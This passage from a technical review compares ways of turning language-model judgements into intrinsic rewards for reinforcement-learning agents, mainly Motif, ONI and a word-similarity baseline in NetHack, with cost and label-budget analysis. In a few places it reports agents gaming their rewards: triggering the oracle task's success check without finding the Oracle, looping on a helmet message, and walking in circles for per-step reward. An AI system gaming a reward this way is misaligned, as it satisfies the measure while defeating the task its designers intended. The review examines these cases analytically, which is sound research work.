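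A reward model that has seen only a handful of labels can easily overfit. ONI therefore gives its reward model only a few updates each time new labels arrive until it has collected 25,000, then trains it continuously. A typical run collected about 810,000 labels in 19 to 20 hours, so at a steady rate this start-up period would last a little over half an hour, or some 60 million of the run's two billion steps. The policy is already training during this period, using rewards from a model that has barely started to learn.

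### Three ways to turn labels into rewards

Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of reward within this system. The simplest, ONI-retrieval, uses the table directly. The prompt asks the language model whether a single caption is helpful for making progress in the game. An extremely helpful caption gets the label 1, and anything harmful, neutral or only mildly good gets 0. If H(c) is the stored label for caption c, the intrinsic reward is

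$$r_{\text{int}}(c) = \begin{cases} H(c) & \text{if } c \text{ is in the table} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This method has no reward model and almost nothing to tune. The drawback is that each label applies to only one exact wording. If the table contains "You kill the newt!" but not "You kill the gecko!", the agent gets no reward for killing the gecko until the language model has labelled that caption.

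ONI-classification asks the same question but trains a network on the answers. For each observation o, the network estimates the probability p(o) that the language model would call its caption helpful. The reward is 1 if this probability is above a threshold η, and 0 if it isn't:

$$r_{\text{int}}(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(o) > \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The network can now reward the gecko because its caption resembles the one about the newt. The main experiments use a threshold of η = 0.5, but thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7 worked about as well on the four tasks, as did using the probability itself as the reward. Zheng and colleagues think this is because the language model labels each caption only once. With no conflicting labels to average, the network's estimates are close to 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold hardly matters.

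Neither of these rewards reflects how good an event is, so a few gold pieces and a rare artefact each earn 1. ONI-ranking, the third version, can give them different rewards because it learns from comparisons, as Motif does.

Motif then rescales its network's output with a mean, a standard deviation and a cutoff that it computes once from its finished data set. ONI never has a finished data set. ONI-ranking therefore keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ over the agent's experience, and computes

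$$z(o) = \frac{r_\phi(o) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r_{\text{int}}(o) = \begin{cases} z(o) & \text{if } z(o) > \nu \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where r_φ(o) is the network's raw output. The cutoff ν is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The journal version of the paper sets ν to 0, so every above-average observation earns something. (Another version gives 1.96 in its main text and 0 in its appendix. If the rewards really followed a bell curve, 1.96 would leave only the top 2.5%, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.)

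Normalizing the network's output with a running mean can change an event's reward even when the output for that event stays the same. Suppose the raw output for opening a door is 2, the running mean is 1 and the standard deviation stays at 1. The reward for opening the door is 1. If the agent improves and good events become common, the mean may rise to 1.5, which lowers the reward to 0.5. Once the mean passes 2, opening the door brings no reward.

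ONI-ranking keeps a list of every caption the agent has seen, rather than a last-in-first-out queue, and draws both captions in each pair at random from the whole list. The list includes repeats, and when Zheng and colleagues removed them, the agent failed to learn. Near the end of a run, most of the captions ONI-ranking draws come from earlier policies, so it follows the current policy least closely of the three versions of ONI.

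In the last step, ONI, like Motif, divides each of the three rewards by the cube of the episodic count, multiplies the result by a weight β and adds it to the task's reward.

### Results in NetHack

Zheng and colleagues trained each agent for two billion steps and ran every experiment with five seeds. For comparison, they reran Motif and an agent trained on the task's reward alone. The task-reward agent did reasonably well on the score task, where the reward is dense, but failed completely on the oracle task and the two harder staircase tasks.

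ONI-classification matched Motif on the score task and both staircase tasks. On the oracle task it did worse than Motif, but still far better than the agent with only the task's reward. ONI-retrieval was consistently slightly worse than ONI-classification. ONI-ranking brought no significant gain over ONI-classification, even though it is the only one of the three that can express degrees of reward.

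The researchers also trained agents with no task reward, and ONI-classification beat Motif on three of the four measures of progress. The three were probably gold, dungeon level and places visited, because the other version of the paper describes ONI-classification as the best on those and ONI-ranking as the best on experience level.

ONI achieved this without the experience that went into Motif's data. Zheng and colleagues put that experience at a billion extra steps, the length of one of the ten runs that produced the original data. On these tasks, then, an agent can learn a useful reward from scratch, from its own games, while it learns to play. This is the best reply to the circularity problem because it shows that the score-trained players weren't necessary.

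With five runs per method, however, finding no difference is fairly weak evidence that the methods matched. The oracle result is also hard to interpret. Motif's agents had triggered the success check without going to the Oracle, and Zheng and colleagues knew this when they kept the task. They report how often their agents succeeded but not how. ONI-classification's lower success rate could mean that it was worse at finding the Oracle, or only that it was less likely to discover how to trigger the check without going there.

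### What changed besides the timing

None of the three versions of ONI differs from Motif only in when the labels arrive, so these results don't directly compare a fixed reward with a changing one.

| | Motif | ONI-ranking | ONI-classification | ONI-retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the captions | Stored games of score-trained agents | Agent's own games | Agent's own games | Agent's own games |
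| Question to the language model | Which of two is better? | Which of two is better? | Is this one extremely helpful? | Is this one extremely helpful? |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | None | None | Four | Four |
| Input to the reward | Message | Message and game state | Message | Exact wording of the message |
| Reward before the count | Graded | Graded | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Cutoff | Median of a fixed data set | Mean of the agent's experience | Probability of 0.5 | None |
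| Weight β, score task | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight β, other tasks | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

ONI-ranking is the closest counterpart to Motif, with the same prompt, kind of label and loss. But according to the paper's appendix, its reward model takes both the game state and the message as input, while Motif's takes only the message. This difference could help or hurt. The language model judges messages alone, so the game state can't explain its preferences any better than the messages do. With the extra input, the network can also give the same message different rewards on different screens, and some of those differences may be accidents of the training data.

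Motif and ONI-ranking also differ in their cutoffs. Motif's data set consists mostly of screens with text, whereas ONI-ranking averages over everything the agent sees, including the 80% to 90% of NetHack screens that have no message. If those screens get low rewards, they pull the average down, and ONI-ranking will reward many ordinary messages whose reward Motif would cut to zero.

ONI-classification has the better results and is the version that supports the headline claim, but it differs more from Motif. Although both take only the message as input, ONI-classification changes the question, the form of the label and the prompt. Its prompt contains four worked examples of how to label particular captions. Three illustrate extremely helpful messages: killing a goblin and gaining a level, hearing someone count money, and picking up five gold pieces. Motif's prompt mentions gold and monsters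 in a single general sentence. Gold is one of the measures without task reward, and probably one of the three on which ONI-classification won, so part of that win may be due to the examples.

The methods were also tuned differently. ONI-classification and ONI-retrieval, the two simpler versions of ONI, use a larger weight β on the sparse-reward tasks than on the score task, and Zheng and colleagues found that the larger value helps on the sparse-reward tasks. Motif ran with its default settings, which use the same β for every task instead of one suited to each kind. This difference matters even though the raw values of β aren't comparable between methods, because a Motif reward can exceed 1 and a classification reward can't.

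The choice of language model turns out to be a small confound when comparing Motif with ONI. The original Motif used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so its labels might have been better or worse than ONI's for reasons unrelated to timing. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on the score or oracle tasks.

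### What learning online contributed

The experiment therefore shows only that one particular system, which gathers its own captions and uses a simpler question with more examples, performs about as well as Motif on most of these tasks. It doesn't show that online learning in general is as good as learning in advance, or how much of the system's performance comes from changing the reward during training.

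A fairly simple control would be to freeze the reward model that ONI-classification has at the end of a run and train a new agent on it from scratch. If the new agent did just as well, online learning would have been useful as a way of gathering data, and there would be no sign that the reward needs to keep changing. If it did worse, that would be evidence for letting reward and policy develop together. A second control would train a classifier on Motif's stored games, using ONI's question and examples. The ONI paper includes neither control. Christiano and colleagues directly compared learning the reward in advance with learning it online and found online learning better, but only on simulated robots and Atari games, with labels from a program that knew the true reward.

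ONI-retrieval's table can grow, but ONI never queries the language model about the same caption twice. A caption's reward therefore changes at most once before the division by the count, from 0 to 1 when its label arrives. ONI-retrieval never revises a label in light of what the agent has learned since, yet it performs nearly as well as ONI-classification, whose reward model keeps changing. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from labelling the events that the agent actually meets. An adaptive reward may add to that, but these results give little reason to think it adds much.

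The tasks may be too easy to show it. They all take place at the very beginning of NetHack, where a few kinds of message recur, such as finding a hidden passage or killing a monster, and a table of labels is adequate for that. A much cruder reward, based on the similarity between the words in the caption and the goal, also came close to Motif and ONI on these tasks. Zheng and colleagues expect reward models to outperform the table when captions are more varied, and ranking to do better when observations are more varied. Both predictions are plausible, but their experiments don't test them.

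ONI also only partly escapes the original objection. It never trains on the score in the sparse-reward tasks, but its prompts still include the request from Motif's default prompt to prefer agents that raise the score. ONI also needs an untrained agent to encounter something worth rewarding. In NetHack this happens quickly, because even an unskilled agent will kill a newt or open a door and get a message about it. The label then encourages the agent to repeat such actions, and it gets far enough to see new messages. In an environment where an untrained agent only hit walls and received no messages, the language model would have nothing useful to label, and ONI would face the same problem that led Motif's designers to use the score.

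### Related and later systems

Other groups have used the same schedule. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) obtain a language model's preferences while the agent trains. RL-VLM-F does something similar in robotics with a vision-language model that compares images. These systems make the online approach seem less peculiar to NetHack, though they don't show what caused ONI's results.

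Some NetHack research has moved in another direction. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) uses five rewards written by hand, for revealing more of the map, going back up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. A second policy, the controller, learns how much weight to give each reward and can change the weights during a game. The combined reward therefore adapts to the situation, but its components stay fixed and no language model labels anything. Mikael Henaff, one of the paper's authors, also worked on Motif and ONI. The framework could include learned rewards, such as those from Motif or ONI, but the experiments don't use any.

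They reject the game score as a measure of progress because an agent can raise it indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. A tie between Motif and ONI on the score task is therefore less informative than a tie on the staircase tasks. They also trained for 40 billion steps, and their own method was behind simpler ones until about five billion. Zheng and colleagues stopped at two billion, so the ranking of their methods might have changed with longer training.

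## How much the language model's preferences contribute

Motif and ONI both reward the agent for game messages, and both divide that reward by the cube of the message's episodic count. These two features could explain much of their success without the language model's preferences. NetHack prints messages mostly when something happens, so an agent that looks for new messages will open doors, pick things up and meet monsters however the language model labels those events. If the labels contribute little, it makes little difference whether the language model produces them before or during training.

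### Rewarding every message equally

The most direct control, run by Klissarov and colleagues, removes the language model's judgements but keeps the messages by replacing the learned reward with a value of 1 for every message. Assuming they still divided by the count, the agent's total reward in a game is roughly the number of different messages it has seen, and "Unknown command 'M'." is worth as much as "You kill the newt!"

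They ran this agent, which earned 1 for every message, on the score task, the level 4 staircase task and the oracle task, but discuss its results only together with those of RND and the other novelty methods. None of these methods was competitive with Motif or made meaningful progress towards the Oracle. This is weaker evidence than a dedicated comparison would be, but it suggests that counting messages isn't enough and that something has to separate the useful ones from the rest.

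### A reward based on similar words

A much simpler tool than a language model can do some of that sorting. In ELLM, a method from 2023, a language model proposes goals and the agent earns more reward when a caption is close in meaning to a goal. ELLM calls the language model for every observation, which was impractical for Zheng and colleagues over two billion steps, so they built ELLM-BoW ("bag of words"), a version that makes no language-model calls.

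A person writes one sentence describing the goal. FastText, a library of ready-made word vectors, supplies a list of numbers for each word, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Adding up the vectors of all the words in a text gives a single vector e for the text. The reward for a caption c and a goal g is

$$r(c) = \frac{1}{N(c)^3} \cdot \frac{e(c) \cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(c) \rVert \, \lVert e(g) \rVert}$$

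The second fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. N(c) is the episodic count, as in Motif. This method doesn't require collecting labels or training a reward model.

ELLM-BoW matched or nearly matched Motif and ONI on the four NetHack tasks, and it was also competitive without any task reward. Of all the results, this one counts most against crediting the language model with the gains.

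The reward still contains some knowledge about the game. Its goal sentence comes from Motif's default prompt and lists killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs. Somebody who understood NetHack chose those words, and the word vectors let captions with related words score well too. For example, a caption about killing a newt scores well because "kill" is close to "killing". Motif also did well with its zero-knowledge prompt, which leaves the sentence out, so the aims must have come from Llama 2. A word-similarity reward would presumably do badly with a goal as vague as "make progress in NetHack", but Zheng and colleagues didn't test such a goal.

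### What happens without the count

Zheng and colleagues also ran ELLM-BoW without dividing by the count. Its success rate was zero on all three tasks with sparse rewards.

Motif fails without the count too, at least on the score task, where Klissarov and colleagues found the agent looping endlessly around armour and weapons it couldn't use. If the message "You see here an orcish helm." is worth 1.2 and appears whenever the agent steps onto the helmet, an agent that steps off and on for 1,000 steps sees it 500 times and collects 600. If it spends those steps exploring and finds 100 new messages of the same value, it collects only 120. With the count, the helmet brings in less than 1.5 in total, while exploring still brings in 120. The exact exponent matters little. Motif worked across a wide range of values and broke down only at zero, where the count has no effect.

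| Value of a message | Language model's role | With the count | Without the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every message | None | No meaningful progress on the oracle task | Not reported |
| Word similarity to a goal (ELLM-BoW) | None | Close to Motif and ONI | Zero success on three sparse tasks |
| Learned from comparisons (Motif) | Compares pairs in advance | Strong on most tasks | Fails on the score task |
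| Learned from labels during play (ONI) | Labels the agent's own captions | Close to Motif on most tasks | Not tested |

In these experiments, then, the count is necessary but not sufficient. The values attached to the messages have to be sensible as well, but on the standard tasks they don't have to be very good. All these tasks reward much the same early play, so a rough preference for killing, gold and stairs goes a long way. (A later study replaced the count with preferences over sequences of events, which worked only when the preferences were collected online.)

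### Two goals that share their words

Zheng and colleagues wanted a task where rough values aren't enough, so they trained agents on two opposed goals, with no reward from the game. One goal was to collect gold and not fight, and the other was to fight and not collect gold. The two agents trained with ELLM-BoW collected nearly the same amount of gold and killed nearly the same number of monsters, while with ONI one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

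ELLM-BoW fails here because it represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors, which discards word order. Both goals mention gold, combat, killing monsters and the dungeon, and both contain the word "never", but the sum doesn't show which activity "never" applies to. The two goals therefore have similar vectors, and every caption earns a similar reward under both.

The test shows that a language model can use a prohibition that a bag of words can't. Word similarity might have worked better with a goal sentence that praised gold and left out the monsters, but the experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show that word similarity is useless for steering an agent. ONI also received more information about each goal than ELLM-BoW, which had only the goal sentence. Zheng and colleagues relabelled the four examples in ONI's prompt to suit each goal. Under the gold goal, for instance, they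 labelled the example about killing a goblin unhelpful.

This isn't evidence for comparisons in particular, either. The experiment used ONI-retrieval, which looks up a yes-or-no label for each message. (One figure label names ONI-classification instead, but both versions ask the language model the same question.)

Motif's steering experiment does use comparisons, and it isolates their effect better. Only the preference labels differed between its Gold Collector and Monster Slayer agents, so the count can't explain why one collected more gold and the other killed more monsters.

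A larger annotator helped in some experiments but not in others. Motif's agents succeeded at the oracle task much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than with the two smaller versions, although success on this task often meant triggering the check without finding the Oracle. With the newer Llama 3.1, size made no significant difference. The annotator apparently needs a certain level of competence, which even the small version of Llama 3.1 has for early NetHack.

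### Scores, code and similarity in four settings

A language model can also supply a reward without comparing anything. In their 2024 study of web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot arms, Klissarov and colleagues tested four ways of getting a reward from one:

- The model gives each observation a score from 0 to 5.
- The model compares pairs of observations, as in Motif.
- The model writes a program that computes the reward.
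- An encoder turns the observation and a description of the goal into vectors, and the reward is their similarity.

The agents received no reward from the environment. Each result is an average over ten seeds. Llama 3 judged text, and PaliGemma, a small open model that accepts images, judged pictures from the MetaWorld robot-arm tasks. Only comparisons produced a useful reward in all four settings. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, which are short and vary little, but fell far behind in NetHack. Similarity did worst overall.

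That last result seems to contradict the success of ELLM-BoW, but the count may explain the difference. Similarity without the count failed completely in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, and the 2024 study describes dividing by the count only for the reward learned from comparisons. If its similarity reward lacked the count, the study varied both the type of reward and the use of the count. The gap between comparisons and scores in NetHack could have the same cause.

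The "comparison" in MetaWorld was also less direct. PaliGemma is given one image and asked whether it satisfies the task, then is asked the same about a second image. The preference therefore seems to come from two separate yes-or-no answers, similar to those used in ONI-classification.

Programs did badly in the main experiment, but they caught up in MetaWorld when the language model had enough help:

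| Source of the reward | Model | Additional help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code using images | GPT-4o | None | 0% ± 1 |
| Code using images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstrations | 79% ± 7 |
| Code using the robot's measured state | Llama 3 70B | None | 0% ± 1 |
| Code using the robot's measured state | Llama 3 70B | Knowledge of how the environment works | 10% ± 3 |
| Code using the robot's measured state | GPT-4o | None | 5% ± 3 |
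| Code using the robot's measured state | GPT-4o | Knowledge of how the environment works | 76% ± 6 |
| Comparisons of images | PaliGemma | None | 72% ± 8 |

The three best results are too close together to rank, but their requirements differed. Code needed a strong model and either demonstrations or expert knowledge of the environment, while comparisons worked with a much smaller model and needed neither demonstrations nor expert knowledge.

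Learning from comparisons requires an annotator that can interpret the images it compares. On one MetaWorld task, sweeping an object into a hole, agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma was also poor at predicting captions for images of that task. Training it on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o greatly improved the agents that learned from its preferences.

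### Reward code since 2024

Language models have since become better at writing rewards. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in small grid worlds in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. In one, DoorKey-8×8, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Without any added reward, it succeeded 2.3% of the time. With a reward program that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt from a basic prompt, it succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. Some programs solved the task while others were nearly useless, and the standard deviation between runs was 47 points.

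A fuller prompt, which described the environment's data completely and warned against common mistakes, made a large difference. With it, the first programs averaged 79% with Haiku 4.5, 91% with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In KeyCorridor, a harder world, they averaged 52%, 84% and 63%. The researchers also let the models revise their programs after seeing how a short training run went. Opus 5 then reached 99.9% in both worlds, but none of the gains from revision was statistically reliable after correcting for the six tests.

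These programs could read the agent's position and what it was carrying, and had a memory that lasted one episode. The memory let a program give a bonus for the key only once, as the episodic count does in Motif. One program without this protection gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles.

Wang and colleagues didn't compare code with preferences, so their results don't show which is better now. But the results do suggest that the 2024 ranking is out of date for environments where a program can read the relevant facts directly. The case for preferences is stronger where those facts come as varied text or images. Even in the grid worlds, agents failed at some tasks whichever reward they were trained with. When the agent had to move a ball out of the way before unlocking a door, every method succeeded in less than 1% of episodes.

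### Why a reward that resembles a value function helps

Klissarov and colleagues argue that preferences succeed because the learned reward resembles a value function, the estimate of future reward discussed earlier. They found that the learned reward correlated more strongly with the value functions of trained agents than the environment's own reward did. It probably helped that they drew observations for the language model to compare from anywhere in an episode, so it judged intermediate steps as well as outcomes.

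To see why this helps, consider how an agent learns from a delayed reward. The training algorithm multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, and it has to carry information about the reward back through all the steps before it. If an estimate of future reward is already available, the agent doesn't have to look so far ahead. Klissarov and colleagues describe this using a framework called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which replaces the original reward and discount factor with

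$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

Here h(s') is the estimated value of the next state s', and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the problem is unchanged. At λ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward and the estimate for the next state, which is enough to act perfectly if the estimate is perfect. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the new discount factor is 0.891. The number of steps that matter is roughly 1/(1 − discount factor), so it falls from 100 to about 9. When λ is below 1, any error in h affects what the agent learns.

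Motif doesn't shorten the horizon in this way. It simply adds the learned reward to the task's reward, so the framework explains the benefit only by analogy. The difference also helps explain why Motif needs the count. A standard way to use an estimate Φ of a state's value without changing which policy is best is to reward the change in it, as Wang and colleagues note:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

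If standing on the helmet has a value of 1.2 and standing beside it has a value of 0, the agent gains about 1.2 by stepping on and loses 1.2 by stepping off, so the loop yields no net reward. Motif never subtracts a reward it has given, so it relies on the count to make the loop not worth repeating.

The resemblance to a value function also depends on what the language model knows. Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle and called the result Eldrow. The language model's preferences then correlated very poorly with the value function of a near-optimal player. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation. This is good evidence that the preferences reflect knowledge of a task. It is less clear whether that knowledge explains the NetHack results, because neither group measured how well the word-similarity reward correlates with a value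 function.

### Language models as players in 2026

Language models could not play well themselves in 2023 and 2024, which gave more reason to turn their preferences into a reward for another policy. When the Motif researchers used a language model as the player, it made no progress. In the 2024 study, language models asked to write out the next observation were right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

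Cupiał and colleagues returned to the question in 2026, using a measure of progress based on human games. It uses the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level a player has reached to estimate their chance of eventually winning. GPT-5 scored 1.78% when it chose individual game commands and 4.64% when it called ready-made routines. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

Training changes the picture more than model size does. Cupiał and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-4B, a much smaller language model, by reinforcement learning on the game score:

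| Player | Actions | Average deepest level | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, untrained | Game commands | 1.50 | 1.78% |
| GPT-5, untrained | Routines | 5.73 | 4.64% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, untrained | Game commands | 1.17 | 0.29% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained | Game commands | 1.54 | 1.94% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, untrained | Routines | 2.45 | 1.49% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained | Routines | 5.51 | 4.36% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained after imitating a larger model | Routines | 5.86 | 5.25% |

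The case for using a separate policy to make high-level decisions, such as whether to explore or fight, is therefore weaker than it used to be, because a language model can make those decisions reasonably well if something else carries them out. The case still holds for individual commands, because even after training, Qwen-3.5-4B rarely got past the second level when it had to choose every command itself.

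Cost is another reason to keep a small policy network. A game in which GPT-5 chose every command cost about $50 and lasted at most 5,000 steps, so each step cost at least about one cent. At one cent per step, the two billion steps in an ONI run would cost about $20 million. A language model that already played well wouldn't need that much practice, but none of the fourteen models tested came close to playing well.

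A language model that learns by playing may also need a reward like Motif's or ONI's. Cupiał and colleagues trained theirs with a dense reward, the change in game score. In a task that rewards only finding the Oracle, a language model would get as little feedback from its first games as any other policy, and a reward learned from another model's preferences could help it too.

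## What each approach costs in labels, computation and experience

Learning a reward from a language model uses environment steps, annotator calls and elapsed time. Environment steps are the agent's experience, which is much easier to collect in a fast simulator than on a real robot. Annotator calls are the questions sent to the language model. Elapsed time is how long a researcher waits for a trained agent, and extra machines can shorten only some parts of that wait.

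| | Motif | ONI |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps before the agent trains | 10 billion over ten runs (1 billion by Zheng and colleagues' count) | None |
| Environment steps to train one agent | 2 billion in the ONI comparison | 2 billion |
| Labels | 500,000 pairs for each goal | About 810,000 captions for each run |
| Share of the agent's own observations labelled | None | About 0.04% |
| Annotator | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
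| Annotation work | About 360 GPU-hours (V100) | About 20 GPU-hours (A100) |
| Wait before training starts | Collection, then about 45 hours of labelling on eight GPUs | None |
| Time to train one agent on ONI's hardware | At least 17 hours | 19 to 20 hours |

The annotation figures come from different language models and different generations of Nvidia GPU, so they reflect the two projects' setups more than the two approaches.

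### The steps spent collecting data

Zheng and colleagues count one billion extra steps for Motif, which is the length of a single collection run, but Klissarov and colleagues used ten runs, or ten billion steps. That is five times as many steps as ONI uses to train an agent from start to finish.

A similar data set might need only one billion steps of experience, since a single run would supply about a million observations and Motif still did well with about 100,000 pairs. However, neither paper tests a reward model trained on games from a single run, and those games would probably be less varied.

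The work required also depends on what a laboratory needs and what data is already available. A laboratory that wants a score-trained agent as a baseline has to train one anyway, and anyone who uses the published NetHack pairs doesn't have to collect them. A new environment requires all of this work again. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt Motif's method for their grid worlds, each training environment needed a new exploring agent, 5,000 newly labelled pairs and a new reward model, and about 500,000 steps in all. Their own system averaged no more than about 150 language-model calls per training environment and took only thousands of steps in each. But its calls were long, roughly 8,500 tokens each in one set of environments, so comparing only the number of calls exaggerates the difference.

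### What labelling does to speed

On one A100 GPU, ONI's language model labels about 11 captions a second, while the games produce about 30,000 observations a second. At that rate, the model would need more than five years to label everything from a single run.

A sentence-embedding model, which only turns text into a vector, is much smaller than a large language model but still too slow to use at every step. When Zheng and colleagues tried one in their word-similarity baseline, speed fell from 28,000 steps a second to 1,400, even when the program could store and reuse the vectors. At that speed, two billion steps would take more than sixteen days.

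ONI avoids this by labelling few observations and never waiting for the answers:

| What runs alongside the games | Steps per second | Time for 2 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| No annotation | 32,000 | 17.4 hours |
| Language model and table of labels | 30,000 | 18.5 hours |
| Language model and classifier | 26,000 | 21.4 hours |

The times are calculated from the speeds, and the paper's overall figure of 19 to 20 hours falls between the last two. Labelling therefore delays the agent by about an hour, and training a classifier adds roughly three more. The language model also occupies a second GPU for the whole run, which is a larger use of computation than the added hours.

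Motif's labelling was much slower. Labelling 100,000 pairs with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes about 72 GPU-hours on V100 cards, which are an older type than the A100. At that rate, 500,000 pairs take about 360 GPU-hours. The 7-billion-parameter version is a tenth of the size but still takes about 32 GPU-hours per 100,000 pairs, a little under half as long.

Very little of the gap between Motif and ONI comes from labeling in advance rather than online. ONI used a newer GPU and a smaller model, and it prompts that model for a one-sentence analysis of one message, whereas Motif prompts for an analysis of two messages and a comparison. Motif also works with ONI's smaller model. If labeling a pair takes as long as generating two of ONI's captions, the smaller model could label all 500,000 pairs in about 25 hours on one A100.

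### What more labels buy

In NetHack, extra labels did little to improve performance. Zheng and colleagues ran the annotator on one or four V100 cards for the score and oracle tasks. Four cards roughly doubled the number of labels, but performance didn't change significantly. ONI-classification also performed about as well with a V100 as with an A100, although the V100 labels only about half as many observations.

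They then simulated having far fewer labels by randomly discarding some before using the rest to compute the reward. Keeping 10% of the labels did not seriously hurt performance. With 1%, ONI-retrieval's performance collapsed, while ONI-classification did about as well as before.

One percent of 810,000 is about 8,100 labels, which is too few for a lookup table but apparently enough for a classifier, because a classifier can generalise to similar captions. The classifier may not have needed much training either. ONI normally waits for 25,000 labels before training its classifier continuously, so this one never reached continuous training unless Zheng and colleagues lowered that threshold or counted the discarded labels towards it.

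The choice of captions can matter more than their number. ONI-ranking failed without repeated captions, even though its list still held about 70,000 distinct ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the pairs included too few of the captions an agent sees constantly, especially the blank message. That message appears for most of the game, so an error in its reward matters much more than an error in the reward for a rare potion.

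So the 810,000 labels in the cost table are the number ONI's annotator had time to produce, and its classifier seems to need far fewer on these tasks. It might need more on harder tasks with more varied messages.

### Reusing one data set for several goals

A stored data set should become better value as researchers reuse it. Suppose they want agents for k different goals in the same environment. Let C be the GPU time for collecting the data, A the time for labelling it for one goal, and T_f the time for training one agent on the fixed reward. Let T_o be the GPU time for one online run, including its language model. The totals are

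$$\text{in advance: } C + k\,(A + T_f) \qquad\qquad \text{online: } k\,T_o$$

and learning in advance becomes cheaper once

$$k > \frac{C}{T_o - T_f - A}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, reuse never recovers the cost of collection.

Only C is a one-off cost, since each new goal needs new labels and a new agent.

ONI's speeds give a rough estimate of the computation each approach needs on A100 GPUs. An online run takes 20 hours on two GPUs, so T_o is 40 GPU-hours. Training on a fixed reward takes about 17 GPU-hours, not counting the small amount of time needed to compute that reward. Labelling takes 25 GPU-hours for 500,000 pairs, or 5 GPU-hours for 100,000. One collection run of a billion steps takes about 9 GPU-hours, and ten runs take 87.

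| Case | In advance, per goal | Online, per goal | Goals needed to recover one collection run | Goals needed to recover ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 pairs, one agent per goal | 42 | 40 | Never | Never |
| 100,000 pairs, one agent per goal | 22 | 40 | 1 | About 5 |
| 500,000 pairs, five agents per goal | 112 | 200 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 100,000 pairs, one agent per goal, ONI using 1% of its labels | 22 | 20 | Never | Never |

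The third row is closest to ordinary research practice. Researchers train several agents per goal to see how much results vary. Motif reuses the same labels for all of them, whereas ONI collects new labels in every run. Learning in advance therefore requires much less labelling, though ONI could reduce the difference by starting later runs with the labels from earlier ones.

The last row assumes that the language model labels only the captions ONI will keep and that other jobs use its GPU the rest of the time. Once labels are that cheap, there is little left for a stored data set to save. (If Motif could also manage with a few thousand labels, the balance would shift back slightly towards it.)

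Motif uses more environment steps than the online approach, however many agents reuse its reward. Both approaches train each agent for two billion steps, but Motif also needs steps to collect its data. With ten billion collection steps, the extra experience is 500% of the training steps for one agent and 50% for ten. This hardly matters in NetHack, where steps are fast, but it would matter a great deal on a physical robot unless recordings from another source were already available.

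### Fewer steps and more expensive questions in robotics

In robotics, an agent learns from far fewer steps, so its annotator can label a larger share of them. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model to compare pairs of images from the agent's experience. On three simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, the model compared 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 pairs in total. That is 1,000 pairs per 100,000 steps, compared with about 40 captions for ONI.

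Each pair also took two calls, one to describe and compare the images and one to turn that analysis into a label. The full budget therefore allowed up to 40,000 calls. When Wang and colleagues merged the two calls into one, performance fell on three of the four tasks they tested.

A limit on queries can restrict an experiment, as it did for cloth folding. Gemini-Pro labelled the other tasks but did poorly on images of cloth. GPT-4V did much better but had a usage quota, so the researchers capped cloth folding at 500 pairs. At 50 pairs every 1,000 steps, these would run out after 10,000 steps, and the reward model would get no new labels after that. Cloth folding was also the only one of seven tasks where their method did worse than one that took its preferences from the true reward.

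Vision-language models have improved since then, but a small open one may still not be good enough. In preliminary tests for *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) got no successful policies with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead. A robotics laboratory may therefore have to buy every label from a commercial provider. In NetHack, by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter text model works as well as a much larger one.

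### Ranking several images at once

If each call is expensive, one remedy is to learn more from it. Katkuri and colleagues showed the annotator three, four or five images and asked for a complete ranking from best to worst. They trained the reward model with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. For K images, ordered so that image 1 is the best, the probability of the ranking is

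$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(j)}}$$

The formula treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining image. With two images, it is the Bradley–Terry formula.

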